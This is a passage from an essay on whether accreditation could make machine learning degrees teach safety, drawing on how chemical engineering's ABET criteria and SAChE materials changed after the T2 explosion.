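Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2018 that people are building large AI systems much as they built bridges before civil engineering existed. He wanted a new engineering discipline, as chemical engineering had grown out of chemistry. In 2019, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine and was more sceptical. He argued that ethical principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of keeping patients healthy, have long-established professional norms and proven methods for applying them, and answer to courts and licensing bodies. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. Mittelstadt was writing about codes of ethics, but each of his points is also a reason to doubt that a teaching requirement would change what developers do.

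Chemical engineering changed its degrees through accreditation alone, so the lack of licensing in machine learning matters less than it may seem. Doctors must complete accredited training to get the licence they need, but most American chemical engineers work without a licence because states generally exempt engineers employed by manufacturers.

Accreditation reaches fewer people in machine learning. Some leading computer science departments don't seek it, and many developers have degrees in physics or mathematics, or learned from online courses. Chemical engineering has the same problem, as T2's chemist shows, though probably on a smaller scale.

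A more serious difference is that machine learning has no settled safety practice. SAChE could teach established methods, such as how to size a relief valve, and Harding and colleagues suggest using the sections of the federal process safety regulation as a checklist of topics. Machine learning has no comparable list, and researchers have broken many defences against attacks on models soon after they were published. A requirement to teach a particular defence could therefore leave departments teaching one that no longer works.

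Accreditation is also slow. The first evaluations under the new criterion came five years after T2 exploded. ABET typically reviews a degree every six years, so some departments would have had until about 2018. In five years, language model courses went from teaching students to predict text to teaching them to build agents. A requirement can stay useful through such changes only if it states the problem, as the chemical engineers' wording does, and lets teachers choose the methods.

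### What could be copied now

ABET is close to adopting its first criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. CSAB (2026), the lead society for computing degrees within ABET, reports that ABET's computing commission approved them in July. The final vote is due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. The draft that ABET published for comment requires graduates to be able to use AI theories and techniques to design and implement solutions to complex problems. A later revision could add "and identify how those solutions could cause harm" to this requirement.

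Such a clause could be stronger than the chemical engineers'. ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* limits the criteria for a particular branch of engineering to curriculum topics and faculty qualifications. The computing criteria also state what graduates of each kind of degree must be able to do. A computing department that listed safety as a lecture topic would then also need evidence that students could find a fault, such as their answers to an exam question about an unfamiliar reward function.

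The clause would at first reach few students, because these criteria apply only to degrees with AI, machine learning or a similar term in their titles. Most students in core machine learning courses are probably pursuing other degrees, especially computer science. ABET's current computer science criteria do not require any AI, and in February 2025 CSAB dropped a proposal to require substantial coverage of it. The data science criteria mention algorithmic fairness, but a course could meet that requirement without covering safety.

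Departments still have a chance to influence the computer science criteria. In July, the computing commission proposed several new changes to them and to the general criteria for all computing degrees. According to CSAB, the proposals are open for comment for a year, with a final decision in autumn 2027. A department that wants safety taught could propose that any computer science degree with a machine learning course must cover how learned systems fail. This would avoid reopening the argument about whether every student needs to study AI.

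A computing society could collect tested exercises for each core course without waiting for ABET. It could provide solutions and marking guides, and name an editor to replace outdated exercises. It could also run workshops where teachers try the exercises before using them in class. Chemical engineering did all of this with support from industry, whose engineers supplied the practical experience that many lecturers lacked. AI companies could also contribute incident reports, but the editors should be free to use cases that embarrass the companies.

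People without an accredited degree need training they can take on their own. In 2008, SAChE started a student certificate, free to members of AIChE's university chapters, with modules on runaway reactions and chemical reactivity. It issued about 800 certificates in the first year. A similar certificate in machine learning could be open to everyone and require learners to find and repair a faulty objective under supervision. Employers could then ask for it when hiring someone with a physics degree or no degree.
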